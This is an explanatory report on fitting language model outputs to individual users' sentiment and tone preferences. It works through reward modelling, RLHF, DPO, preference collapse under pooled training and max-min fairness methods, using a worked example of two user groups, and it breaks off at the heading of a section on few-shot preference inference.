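# Personalising language model outputs to individual users' sentiment preferences

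## What does it mean to match a text to one user's sentiment preference?

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or word-piece in a text. Companies that turn these models into chatbots and writing assistants usually train them further by having people compare sample answers, then making the kind of answer people preferred more probable. They usually pool everyone's judgements, which produces one style of writing for all users. Personalisation instead fits the output to a particular user. Users differ in how favourable they like a text to be (some want a glowing film review, others a harsh one), and they also differ in how they like an assistant to talk to them. These are separate preferences, though much of the research literature treats them as one.

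### Sentiment, tone and style

Suppose someone types "Review this film" and gets one of the following answers.

| Answer | Sentiment | Tone | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A triumph. The leads are superb and the ending is worth the wait." | positive | neutral | short, plain |
| "A failure. The leads are wooden and the ending is not worth the wait." | negative | neutral | short, plain |
| "You're in for a treat! The leads are superb, and I hope you love that ending." | positive | warm | chatty |
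| "I'm sorry, I know you were looking forward to this one. The leads are wooden." | negative | warm | chatty |
| "Notwithstanding its length, the picture rewards the patient viewer, chiefly through its leads." | positive | neutral | formal |

Sentiment is how positive or negative a text is about its subject. Tone is how it addresses its reader, such as warmly, bluntly or sarcastically. Style covers wording and form, such as length, formality and vocabulary. The "triumph" and "failure" answers differ only in sentiment, while the apology shows that a text can be kind to its reader while criticising the film. The critic I. A. Richards made nearly the same distinction between sentiment and tone in *Practical Criticism* in 1929. *IA Richards' Concept of Four Kinds of Meaning* (2016) summarises his scheme, in which "feeling" is the writer's attitude towards the subject and "tone" is the writer's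 attitude towards the audience.

Computer scientists who work on text style transfer (rewriting a text in another style while keeping its content) commonly count sentiment as a style. *Text Style Transfer* (2020), a survey of that work, lists sentiment and formality among the most popular benchmarks. *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (2021) supports the objection that sentiment is not independent of content. The objection seems right, because replacing "film" with "picture" in a film review leaves its claims unchanged, but replacing "superb" with "wooden" reverses one of them.

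"Sentiment" is also used to mean tone. Arena's *Sentiment Control* is a 2025 analysis of votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots. A language model sorted the answers from "very negative" to "very positive", under instructions to ignore how positive the content was and judge only the chatbot's language and emotional expression. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones (54%), which Arena attributes to requests such as "Roast me". The data are observational, so cheerful answers may have won because they were better in other ways. The 64% figure is also not a measure of any one voter's preference. It could arise if voters in general mildly prefer cheerful answers, or if a large group always prefers them and a smaller group never does.

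### Whose opinion is it?

Take a user, Anna, who enjoys reading enthusiastic reviews and who hated the film she saw last night.

Matching a text to a user's sentiment preference can involve three tasks: writing what the user wants to read, writing in the user's name, and addressing the user. Suppose a user likes reading enthusiastic reviews but hated a particular film. If she asks for a review of it to read for entertainment, and not for advice on buying a ticket, an enthusiastic one suits her, whatever she thought of the film. If she asks for a draft to post under her name, it has to be scathing, even though she likes reading raves, because it will tell other people what she thinks. In both cases the assistant will also say something to her directly, such as "Here's your draft!" or just "Draft below", and neither her taste in reviews nor her opinion of the film determines which she would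 prefer.

The reviews Anna reads to the end are evidence of what to give her to read, while the reviews she has written are evidence of what to write for her. If a system correctly learned from her old posts that she is harsh on films, and then gave her harsh reviews to read, it would be using that evidence for the wrong task. *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) makes much the same distinction, between catering to a user's preferences and replicating the user's behaviour. Experiments often blur it. *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) describes its review task as matching a user's "writing style", although its simulated users differ in whether they favour positive or negative reviews and concise or verbose ones.

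### Stated and inferred preferences

Anna could say what she likes. In December 2025 OpenAI added controls to ChatGPT for warmth, enthusiasm and emoji, with settings such as More, Less and Default (Storyboard18, *OpenAI lets users control ChatGPT's enthusiasm and emoji use*, 2025). These controls record a stated preference about tone and style. A preference can also be inferred from behaviour. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (2025) tests whether models follow both kinds. In some of its dialogues the user states the preference in a sentence, in others the user accepts or rejects options that the assistant offers, and in the hardest the user reveals it only once, while talking about something else.

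In *APM* (2026), users never state their preferences about tone, length or formality. The paper links each user's attributes to preferences at random, so a model cannot do well by guessing from stereotypes and has to use the conversation history.

Inferring a user's sentiment preference assumes that the preference is stable. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) lists tone among the behavioural preferences, which are often stable across tasks, while Xie and colleagues stress that the same person may want a different tone or style in a different context. For example, Anna might always like a dry assistant but want rave reviews only when she is tired.

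Asking the user what she prefers can also mislead, because people's stated preferences can differ from what they reward. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, studied 1,396 people in PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. The participants first rated how much seven attributes of AI answers mattered to them, including factuality, safety and creativity, and then rated 29,347 answers from 21 models. Those who prioritised an attribute favoured answers from models that other participants perceived as strong on it, but did not favour answers that scored higher on a measure of the attribute computed from the text.

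Concrete requests were more informative. People who had asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings. But the best use of personal information improved the prediction of unseen choices by only 0.13 percentage points, while a stronger model of everyone's pooled data improved it by 1.11. There was little data on each person, with a median of six conversations, and neither sentiment nor tone was among the seven attributes. "Be warmer" seems more like "be shorter" than "be factual", so stated preferences about tone may help prediction more than these figures suggest. This is a guess that Chen and colleagues did not test.

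### From choices to a reward

The standard raw material is the preference pair: two responses to one prompt, with a label for the one the user prefers. To learn from pairs, researchers assume that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score, its reward $r(x,y)$, and that a larger gap in reward makes the choice more predictable. The Bradley–Terry model, from a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry, turns the gap into a probability:

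$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma(d), \qquad d = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose that for Anna a glowing review has reward 2.0 and a scathing one 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and $1/(1+e^{-1.5})$ is about 0.82, so she should pick the glowing review about 82% of the time. Adding ten points to both rewards doesn't change this probability, because it depends only on the difference. Ben prefers scathing reviews, so his two rewards are reversed, and he should pick the glowing review about 18% of the time.

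Nobody observes the rewards, so a program has to estimate them. A reward model is typically a copy of the language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the pairs, where $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the other. With the rewards above, the loss is 0.20 if the user chooses the glowing review and 1.70 if they choose the scathing one, so the surprising choice changes the model much more. The resulting scores reflect the preferences of whoever supplied the labels. If Anna and Ben supply them together, fitting one reward model averages their choice probabilities. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) shows this for groups of people who disagree.

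### From a reward to a model

A reward model only scores text. To get a model that writes what scores well, one could train for reward alone, but that tends to end in gibberish that happens to please the scorer. Researchers therefore subtract a penalty for straying from the reference model, the language model as it stood before preference training:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

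Here $\pi$ is the model in training, and $\pi(y|x)$ the probability that it answers $x$ with $y$. The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the average of $\log \pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ over the texts that the new model writes. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part. The weight β sets the price of distance. This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

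In words: take the reference model's probability for each text, multiply it by the exponential of reward over β, and divide by the total $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. Imagine that only two reviews exist and that the reference model writes the glowing one 40% of the time. With the rewards above, the ideal model writes it this often:

| β | For Anna | For Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 47% | 33% |
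| 1 | 75% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 93% | 3% |

A large β keeps both users' models close to the reference model, while a small β lets the reward dominate, so the two models diverge. The columns differ only in the rewards, which is why Xie and colleagues define personalised alignment by adding the user, $u$, as a third argument to the reward, $r(x,y,u)$. Under the formula, a text that has zero probability in the reference model also has zero probability in Ben's model, however much he would enjoy it.

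In practice, the formula cannot be computed directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible text. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) approaches the same result by trial and error. Engineers first train the language model on good examples of the task, then fit a reward model to people's choices. The language model then generates texts, and an algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts it to increase the reward minus the penalty.

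Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. Solving the formula for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x) + \log Z(x)\big]$$

The awkward $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses in a pair, and Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between their rewards, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that involves the two language models and the labels:

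$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

We can check this against Anna's row for β = 1. The probability of her glowing review rose from 0.40 to 0.749, and the logarithm of that ratio is 0.63. The probability of her scathing review fell from 0.60 to 0.251, which gives −0.87. The difference is 1.5, which equals the gap between her rewards. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to increase this difference between the preferred text and the other. Each step raises the probability of the preferred text and lowers that of the other, most strongly where the model still ranks the pair in the wrong order. The KL penalty is still included through the ratios to the reference model.

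### Why sentiment became the test case

All of this needs labels, which are slow and expensive to collect from people. Sentiment is one of the few properties of a text that a small program can judge tolerably well. As *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* notes, it has distinctive markers in the vocabulary, and large datasets of positive and negative text already existed, such as the IMDb film reviews that Maas and colleagues published in 2011. An experimenter can train a classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories) on such data and use it in place of a human annotator, recording which of two continuations it rates more positive. The classifier also serves as the true reward, so the experimenter can measure exactly how much reward a method has gained, which is impossible with a human, whose reward can't be observed.

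In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI tested their method with a simulated labeller before turning to people. They trained a sentiment classifier on Amazon product reviews and had the language model GPT-2 continue passages from novels. The simulated labeller always chose the continuation that the classifier scored higher. Training a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 with 20,000 to 60,000 of these choices raised its scores nearly as much as training it directly on the classifier's score.

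Next they hired human labellers and used a larger GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. The labellers saw four continuations and picked the most "positive and happy" one (the reward loss works for four options as well as two). After training on 5,000 choices, a majority of three labellers preferred the trained model's continuation to the untrained model's in 88% of 1,024 passages. Training on four times as many choices made no clear difference. The comparison with the model trained on the classifier is more informative. Labellers preferred the model trained on human choices in 77% of passages.

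The instructions asked labellers to consider the moods of the characters and the narrator, which a classifier trained on product reviews may detect poorly. Whatever the cause, the classifier was clearly an imperfect substitute for human judgements of positive text, even in this simple task.

The labellers also often disagreed. Any two chose the same best continuation 38% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance, while two of the paper's authors agreed 62% of the time. The labellers were all following the same instruction rather than reporting what they enjoyed, so the experiment doesn't measure how individuals' tastes differ.

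"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" describes one model that was accidentally trained to write negative text instead of positive text. A programming error flipped the signs of both the reward and the penalty, so training produced fluent text with the most negative sentiment possible. Because the instructions had told labellers to give sexually explicit passages low ratings, the model soon wrote nothing else. Reversing a reward for happy text therefore did not produce the kind of harsh review Ben wants.

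Four years later, Rafailov and colleagues used sentiment again, this time on IMDb film reviews, to compare DPO with PPO. They trained GPT-2-large on the reviews, gave it the first two to eight tokens of 25,000 of them, and sampled four continuations of each. Four continuations make six pairs, giving 150,000 pairs in total, which an off-the-shelf sentiment classifier labelled according to which text was more probably positive. Across 22 training runs with different settings (β between 0.05 and 5 for DPO), they measured how much reward each method achieved at each distance from the reference model. DPO achieved the most at every distance, even against a version of PPO that had direct access to the classifier.

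The result is a clean comparison of training methods because the reward is known, but it shows less about readers. The same classifier labelled the pairs and graded the outcome, and the paper's human evaluation covered summaries of forum posts, not film reviews. The classifier also chose the more positive text every time, even when the difference was tiny, whereas under the Bradley–Terry model a person's choices would vary when two texts were almost equally positive.

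Both experiments used positive sentiment as the target for everyone, though the method does not require a shared target. To serve a simulated Ben, an experimenter only has to swap the two texts in each of the 150,000 pairs and train again. A real Ben would have to read and compare the pairs himself, which is why later methods such as FSPO try to learn from a handful of comparisons per user.

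## What happens when users with different sentiment preferences train one shared model?

Swapping the labels on the training pairs would give Ben his own model. Pooled training instead fits one model to both his and Anna's choices, without recording who made each choice.

### A 70/30 example

Suppose 100 users compare a positive and a negative review of the same film. Seventy of them prefer positive reviews, like Anna, and thirty prefer negative ones, like Ben. People are not perfectly consistent, so each user picks the kind they prefer 90% of the time. The share of all choices that go to the positive review is

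$$0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.66$$

To fit these choices, a reward model has to score the positive review higher by ln(0.66/0.34), which happens to be about 0.66 too. A model fitted only to Anna's group would have a gap of ln 9, or about 2.2, and one fitted only to Ben's group would have a gap of about −2.2. The pooled reward therefore describes someone who mildly prefers positive reviews, though none of the 100 users has that mild preference. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) call this person a "mythical user" in *Distortion of AI Alignment*.

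The pooled choices would look the same if all 100 users had a mild preference and each picked the positive review 66% of the time. In that case, one mildly positive model would suit everybody. Telling the two cases apart requires a record of who made each choice.

If the reference model writes positive and negative reviews equally often, the formula for the ideal model gives odds of $e^{0.66/\beta}$ for positive text. With β = 1, the trained model writes positive text 66% of the time. With β = 0.1, it does so 99.9% of the time, and Ben gets a negative review about once in 760 requests. The 30% who disagree have almost no effect on the output, although their choices were in the data.

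Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme form of this "preference collapse". In their simplest case, 51% of labellers prefer one response and 49% the other. The reward model correctly gives the first a slightly higher score, and a model trained to maximise reward with no KL penalty then produces only that response, so collapse can happen even when the reward model is accurate. The KL penalty softens the effect but pulls the output towards what the reference model wrote. If the reference model wrote positive reviews 40% of the time instead of 50%, the β = 1 model above would write them 56% of the time, even though users' preferences were the same.

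To fix this, they replace the KL penalty with a bonus for varied output, so that the ideal model produces each response with probability proportional to $e^{r}$. In the example, 66% of its text would be positive, regardless of the reference model. They tested a version of this on two language models, and the distance between the output distribution and the one implied by the reward model fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. These distances compare a language model with a reward model, so they don't show whether readers were more satisfied.

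Matching the mix of reviews to the share of users who want each sentiment may not serve users better overall, because someone who asks for a review gets only one, not a representative sample. If 66% of reviews are positive, Anna's group (70% of users) gets what it wants 66% of the time and Ben's group (30%) gets what it wants 34% of the time, which comes to 56% over all users. Always writing positive reviews satisfies 70% of users, but nobody in Ben's group.

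### Pooled training works like an election

With more than two texts, it is less obvious which one pooled training favours. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who is choosing. They proved that, given unlimited comparisons between randomly drawn pairs, the Bradley–Terry reward ranks texts by their Borda count. This voting rule scores each candidate by the share of voters who prefer it to another candidate, averaged over all the other candidates.

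For example, take four reviews of one film: a rave, a favourable review, a mixed one and a scathing one. Seventy users rank them in that order. The other thirty can't stand gushing, and rank them favourable, mixed, scathing, rave. To keep the sums short, assume that everyone chooses consistently. The rave wins 70% of its comparisons. The favourable review wins two of its three comparisons among the seventy users and all three among the thirty, so its score is

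$$0.7 \times \tfrac{2}{3} + 0.3 \times 1 = 0.77$$

Pooled training gives the favourable review the highest reward, even though 70% of users prefer the rave to it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this as a general property of the usual training objectives, which tend to favour consensus candidates and can override a majority. The favourable review seems a sensible compromise here, but the result depends on which other reviews were in the dataset. If the experimenters had compared only the rave and the favourable review, the rave would have won by 70 to 30.

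The seventy could also get their rave by lying. If they all claimed to like the favourable review least, its score would fall to 0.30 and the rave would win with 0.70. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that any system that aggregates by Borda count creates this incentive to misreport.

None of this helps Ben, who ranks the reviews in the reverse order from the majority. With seventy users like Anna and thirty like Ben, the rave review scores 0.70 and the scathing one 0.30.

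#### Strength of preference

A comparison records which text a person prefers but gives little information about how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would slightly prefer not to read about grants for low-income students, while a minority badly need that information. Training on everyone's comparisons together teaches the chatbot to leave it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that when people always choose what they prefer, no algorithm can reliably rank outputs by their average utility across users from anonymous comparisons, however many it has.

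When choices are noisy, as in the Bradley–Terry model, they carry some information about how strong each user's preference is, but pooling compresses it. A user who picks negative text 99% of the time has a far larger reward gap than one who picks it 90% of the time, but contributes only nine more negative choices per hundred. Suppose 70% of users mildly prefer positive reviews and pick them 75% of the time, while 30% strongly prefer negative ones and pick them 99% of the time. Positive reviews then get 53% of the choices, so the pooled reward favours them, even though the average of the users' own reward gaps (positive minus negative) is −0.61, which favours negative reviews.

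*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) argues that the average reward is the natural target for a model that has to serve several types of user. It also gives an approximate correction to DPO. The correction requires each labelled pair to come with a second one from the same person, which would help reveal whether users' preferences differ. In the 70/30 example, two choices by the same user on the same pair agree 82% of the time, while choices by two random users agree 55% of the time. If everyone had the same mild preference, the two figures would be equal.

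An exact correction needs more labels, because every type of user must label every pair, and it uses only the pairs on which all types agree. Anna's and Ben's groups would agree on 18% of pairs, and in each of those one group has chosen against its usual preference.

Even a perfect correction would not help Ben. The average reward gap in the 70/30 example is 0.7 × 2.2 − 0.3 × 2.2 = 0.88, which is larger than the pooled 0.66, so a model trained on the correct average would write positive reviews slightly more often.

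#### Guarantees for the average user

Gölz and colleagues ask whether pooled training at least serves users well on average. They measure a method by its distortion, which is the average utility users would get from the best possible model divided by the average utility they get from the method's model, in the worst case over all populations. Utilities run from 0 to 1. A parameter *s* (written β in their paper, but unrelated to the KL weight) sets how reliably people choose the text they like more. At *s* = 5, people choose a text with utility 1 over a text with utility 0 in 99.3% of comparisons.

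If each user supplies a single comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about *s*/2, or 2.5 in this case. Nash learning from human feedback achieves this minimum by looking for a model whose texts would not lose a majority of comparisons to those of any other permitted model. RLHF and DPO have a worst-case distortion of at least about *s*, even without a limit on the distance from the reference model. With that limit, their distortion can grow exponentially in *s*.

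These are worst cases, unlike the 70/30 example. There, both groups care equally, so always writing positive reviews is already the best a single model can do for the average user. Nash learning would give the same answer if it were allowed to move far from the reference model, because positive text wins 66% of comparisons.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a 2025 proof by Xiao and others that RLHF respects majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison. Labelling this way would remove the anomaly with the rave and the favourable review, but users in the minority would still be outvoted.

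Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that estimates a spread of scores for each text instead of a single score, so that a wide spread marks texts people disagree about. They tested it on a public dataset of chatbot answers in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one of their models, the text itself accounted for 89% of the variation in scores after training on the helpfulness labels alone, and 77% after training on the harmlessness labels alone. When they mixed the two sets, the figure fell to 53%, which revealed the disagreement without any record of which rater had which instructions. For reviews, the method could flag glowing and scathing ones as contested, but it wouldn't identify which users want which.

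### How much the minority loses

Chakraborty and colleagues derive a lower limit on the harm to a minority from the averaging of choice probabilities. They define the diversity between two groups as the total variation distance between their preference distributions. For a choice between two texts, this is the difference between the groups' probabilities of picking the first one. Anna's group picks the positive review with probability 0.9 and Ben's with probability 0.1, so their diversity is 0.8.

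They then assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features of the text, with the weights collected in a vector φ. Their lemma concerns the distance between the pooled weights φ\* and the weights φ\*ᵤ that would suit group *u*:

$$\|\phi^* - \phi_u^*\| \;\ge\; \frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta(u))}{4D}$$

Here η(*u*) is the group's share of the data and *D* is the maximum length of the feature vector. ε measures how distinctive the group is. It equals the group's diversity from some other group *j* minus the largest diversity between *j* and any of the remaining groups. With only two groups, ε is the diversity between them.

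For Ben's group the numerator is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, which is the distance between the pooled probability of 0.66 and the group's own 0.10. For Anna's group it is 0.24, so the smaller group is further from the pooled reward. The bound is loose. If the only feature is whether a review is positive (so *D* = 1), the lemma gives a minimum difference of 0.14 between the pooled weight and the right one for Ben, but the actual difference is 2.86.

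Their main theorem turns this into a bound on the "alignment gap". This is how much reward, net of the KL penalty, a group loses by using the shared model instead of one trained for it:

$$\text{gap for group } u \;\ge\; C\cdot\frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta(u))}{(4D)^2}, \qquad C = \frac{\lambda_\psi}{4\,\beta^2 L_\pi}$$

The constants λ_ψ and L_π depend on the features and on how small the model's probabilities can get. The exponents in this formula are wrong. The proof in the appendix shows that the gap is at least *C* times the square of ‖φ\* − φ\*ᵤ‖ and then inserts the lemma's bound. Squaring that bound should give ε²(1−η(*u*))² over 16*D*². The published formula squares the 4*D* but leaves ε(1−η(*u*)) as it was. Because this quantity is less than one, its square is smaller, and the theorem claims more than the proof delivers. For Ben's group, 0.56 should be 0.31. (By the same reasoning L_π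 should also be squared.)

At least in the 70/30 example, where the gap can be calculated exactly, the claim that a small, distinctive group loses the most doesn't depend on the formula. A preferred review is worth 2.2 more to each user than the other kind.

| β | Positive text | Loss to Anna's group | Loss to Ben's group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 53% | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 66% | 0.21 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 0.002 | 2.19 |

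At β = 0.1, the shared model is almost perfect for Anna, but Ben loses nearly all the benefit he would have had from his own model.

Chakraborty and colleagues also measured the effect on reward models. They simulated users by having GPT-4 choose between responses while following a written preference. One group (P1A) wanted answers an elementary school pupil could understand, and the other (P1B) wanted answers only a PhD student in the field could follow. These preferences concern style, so the results are only indirect evidence about sentiment. The table gives the share of test choices that a single reward model predicted correctly as P1A came to dominate the training data.

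| Ratio of users | Majority | Minority | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.608 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.588 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 0.568 |

At a ratio of 2:1, accuracy for the minority fell below 0.5, the level expected from guessing. At 10:1 the model got the minority's choices wrong more often than right because it had learned the opposite preference. Weighted by group size, overall accuracy would be 0.69 at 10:1, the same as at 1:1, so it would have hidden the minority's low accuracy.

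### Finding the groups and helping the worst-off

*MaxMin-RLHF* proposes a remedy in two stages. The first stage sorts users into groups that nobody has labelled, using a version of the expectation-maximisation algorithm. The experimenter decides on the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each. The algorithm then repeats two steps:

1. For each user, calculate how probable each reward model makes all of that user's recorded choices, and assign the user to the model with the highest probability.
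2. Retrain each reward model on the choices of the users assigned to it.

The algorithm stops when the assignments stop changing. This can work because a user's choices can be far more probable under one group's reward model than under the other's. If a user picked the positive review in nine out of ten comparisons, a reward model for Anna's group gives that record a probability of 0.039, while one for Ben's group gives it less than one in a billion. A single comparison per user would provide much less evidence. In the experiments with GPT-4 as the users, the 60 training users were split evenly between two groups, and the algorithm had sorted all of them correctly after four rounds. These were clean conditions, because everyone in a group followed the same written instruction and the experimenters knew that there were two groups.

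The second stage trains one language model for everybody, with a different aim:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{u}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

At each step, the algorithm computes each group's average reward under the current model, picks the group with the lowest, and makes one PPO update to raise that group's reward. When another group becomes the worst off, the updates switch to it. Because the choice depends on average reward, a group's size no longer matters. The principle comes from egalitarian theories of justice, under which a society should be judged by how its worst-off members fare.

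"Worst off" assumes that different groups' rewards are on the same scale, which the Bradley–Terry model does not ensure. Adding ten points to all of Ben's rewards changes none of his predicted choices, but it would stop the algorithm from ever treating his group as the worst off. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) avoids this zero-point problem by measuring how much better each person fares than if the system had chosen between two options at random.

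#### The film-review experiment

Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method with GPT-2 on film reviews. They simulated a majority (80% of the data) that preferred whichever continuation a sentiment classifier rated more positive, and a minority (20%) that preferred the shorter one. Each group was indifferent to the other's criterion.

Ordinary RLHF on the pooled data produced very positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted. The max-min version produced reviews that were both positive and short.

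They then moved to a larger model, Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating the users and judging the results. The P3 data are closest to this report's subject because they concern tone. Group P3A wanted responses that were "friendly, witty, funny, and humorous, like a close friend", and group P3B wanted unfriendly ones. The instructions come from Jang and colleagues' *Personalized Soups*. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each trained model's answer to the untrained model's under ordinary RLHF with a single reward model.

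| Training | Friendly group | Unfriendly group |
|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 57.8% | 55.6% |
| Single reward, 1:1 | 55.9% | 52.6% |
| Single reward, 2:1 | 55.6% | 48.9% |
| Single reward, 6:1 | 58.1% | 46.7% |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 56.0% | 45.0% |

As the unfriendly group shrank, ordinary training served it worse, while max-min training caused little loss for the friendly group. The other two pairs of groups showed the same pattern. But the test used only 50 prompts, so each percentage has a standard error of about seven points, and the difference between max-min training and a balanced single reward is much smaller than that.

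The max-min win rates, 58% and 56%, are also low for a model that is supposed to suit both groups. A model that was friendly half the time and unfriendly half the time would have a 50% win rate with both groups if each group always preferred its own tone to the untrained model's answer and always rejected the other tone. The measured rates are not far above that. They could reflect such a mixture or a general improvement in the answers, and the win rates alone don't show which.

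#### When the minority is very small

Max-min training optimises for the worst-off group regardless of its size, but a small group's reward model is still trained on little data. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the GPT-2 experiment with different group proportions and found that the minority needed to be about 20% of the data before max-min training brought it close to parity.

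MaxMin-RLHF trains a separate reward model for each group, whereas SharedRep-RLHF lets the groups share part of one. The shared layer learns from everyone's choices, and each group has its own small set of weights on top of it. In the paper's analysis, the error in a group's reward shrinks with the square root of the size of the whole dataset, rather than of the group's own data. For a group that supplied 1% of the comparisons, this makes the error ten times smaller.

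In the film-review test, the majority wanted short text, while the minority wanted text that was both positive and short, with sentiment making up 70% of the minority's score. In a second test, which used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on school mathematics problems, the majority wanted brief, correct answers and the minority wanted correct answers with elaborate, Socratic reasoning. Both tests used formulas and classifiers in place of users. The table gives the minority's average score.

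| Minority share | Films, MaxMin | Films, SharedRep | Maths, MaxMin | Maths, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Max-min training on the true scores, which no real developer would have, reached 0.808 on films and 0.415 on maths. Sharing a layer closed nearly half of the shortfall on films when the minority was 1%. It did better than MaxMin-RLHF on films at every minority proportion, but MaxMin-RLHF did better on maths once the minority reached 15%. MaxMin-RLHF also scored higher on maths with a 1% minority than with 5% or 10%, which is hard to explain except by variation between training runs.

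Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that the film test suits their method, because both groups want brevity and the model can learn about it from the majority's data. It is less clear what Ben would gain. In their theory a group's weights can't be negative, so the reward model can't represent his taste as the reverse of Anna's. It would have to learn to score negative text highly, mainly from the few people who like it. The version they built has an ordinary output unit for each group on top of the shared layer. That unit could presumably learn a negative weight, in which case the majority's choices would be very informative about Ben's taste. The groups came closest to being opposed in the maths test, where brevity made up 80% of the majority's score and elaborate reasoning 80% of the minority's, with only correctness in common. The mixed results of that test may therefore be a better guide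 to Ben's case than the film results, though neither test set positive sentiment against negative.

### Can one text satisfy both groups?

In the film-review experiments, one text could satisfy everyone, because a review such as "Superb. Go and see it." is both positive and short. Ordinary RLHF neglected the minority there because it optimised the wrong objective, and a better objective fixed this with little loss to the majority.

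Positive and negative sentiment don't combine in this way, because making a review more positive makes it less negative, so anything that pleases Anna more pleases Ben less. If the model writes positive text with probability *p*, Anna's group gets what it wants with probability *p* and Ben's with probability 1 − *p*. The max-min objective maximises the smaller of the two, which gives *p* = 0.5. Each group then gets the wrong review half the time, even if Ben is only one user in a thousand.

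Wojtowicz and colleagues' framework gives the same result. It represents each person's preferences as one vector and a model's effects as another, and the person's welfare is the product of the two. If Ben's vector is exactly the negative of Anna's, every gain for her is an equal loss for him. The worse-off of the two can therefore get at most zero, which on the framework's scale is no better than choosing at random.

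Other rules for combining preferences divide the output differently. Under random dictatorship, the system draws a user at random for each request and writes what that user would like. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that nobody can gain by misreporting under this rule, since a user's stated preference only counts when the system draws that user. They also consider rules that maximise total welfare while limiting how much any group may lose. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes alignment in proportion to the population, which would presumably also produce about 70% positive text in the 70/30 example. The table applies several rules to this example.

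| Rule | Positive text | Anna's group satisfied | Ben's group satisfied | All users satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward, β = 0.1 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.1% | 70% |
| Random dictatorship | 70% | 70% | 30% | 58% |
| Pooled reward, β = 1 | 66% | 66% | 34% | 56% |
| Max-min | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Every step towards equal treatment lowers the total, because each review written to suit Ben is more than twice as likely to reach someone like Anna as someone like Ben. Choosing between these rules is a question of fairness that more data or a larger model wouldn't answer.

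A compromise between the two groups' preferences can sometimes do better than the coin toss. Suppose each user values their favourite kind of review at 1 and the opposite kind at 0. If both groups value a balanced review at 0.6, max-min training should always produce balanced reviews, since a coin toss is worth only 0.5 to each group. If they find balanced reviews dull and value them at 0.4, the coin toss is better. Compromise may be easier on tone than on sentiment, because an assistant can be dry and still considerate, while a review that hedges every judgement may be of little use to either group.

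All of these rules assume that the model has no information about who is asking. With that information, it could write Anna a positive review and Ben a negative one, and satisfy both every time. *MaxMin-RLHF* comes close to this. Its clustering step identifies which group each training user belongs to, but the method uses those groups to train a single model that treats all users alike.

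## How can a model infer a user's preference from a few comparisons?

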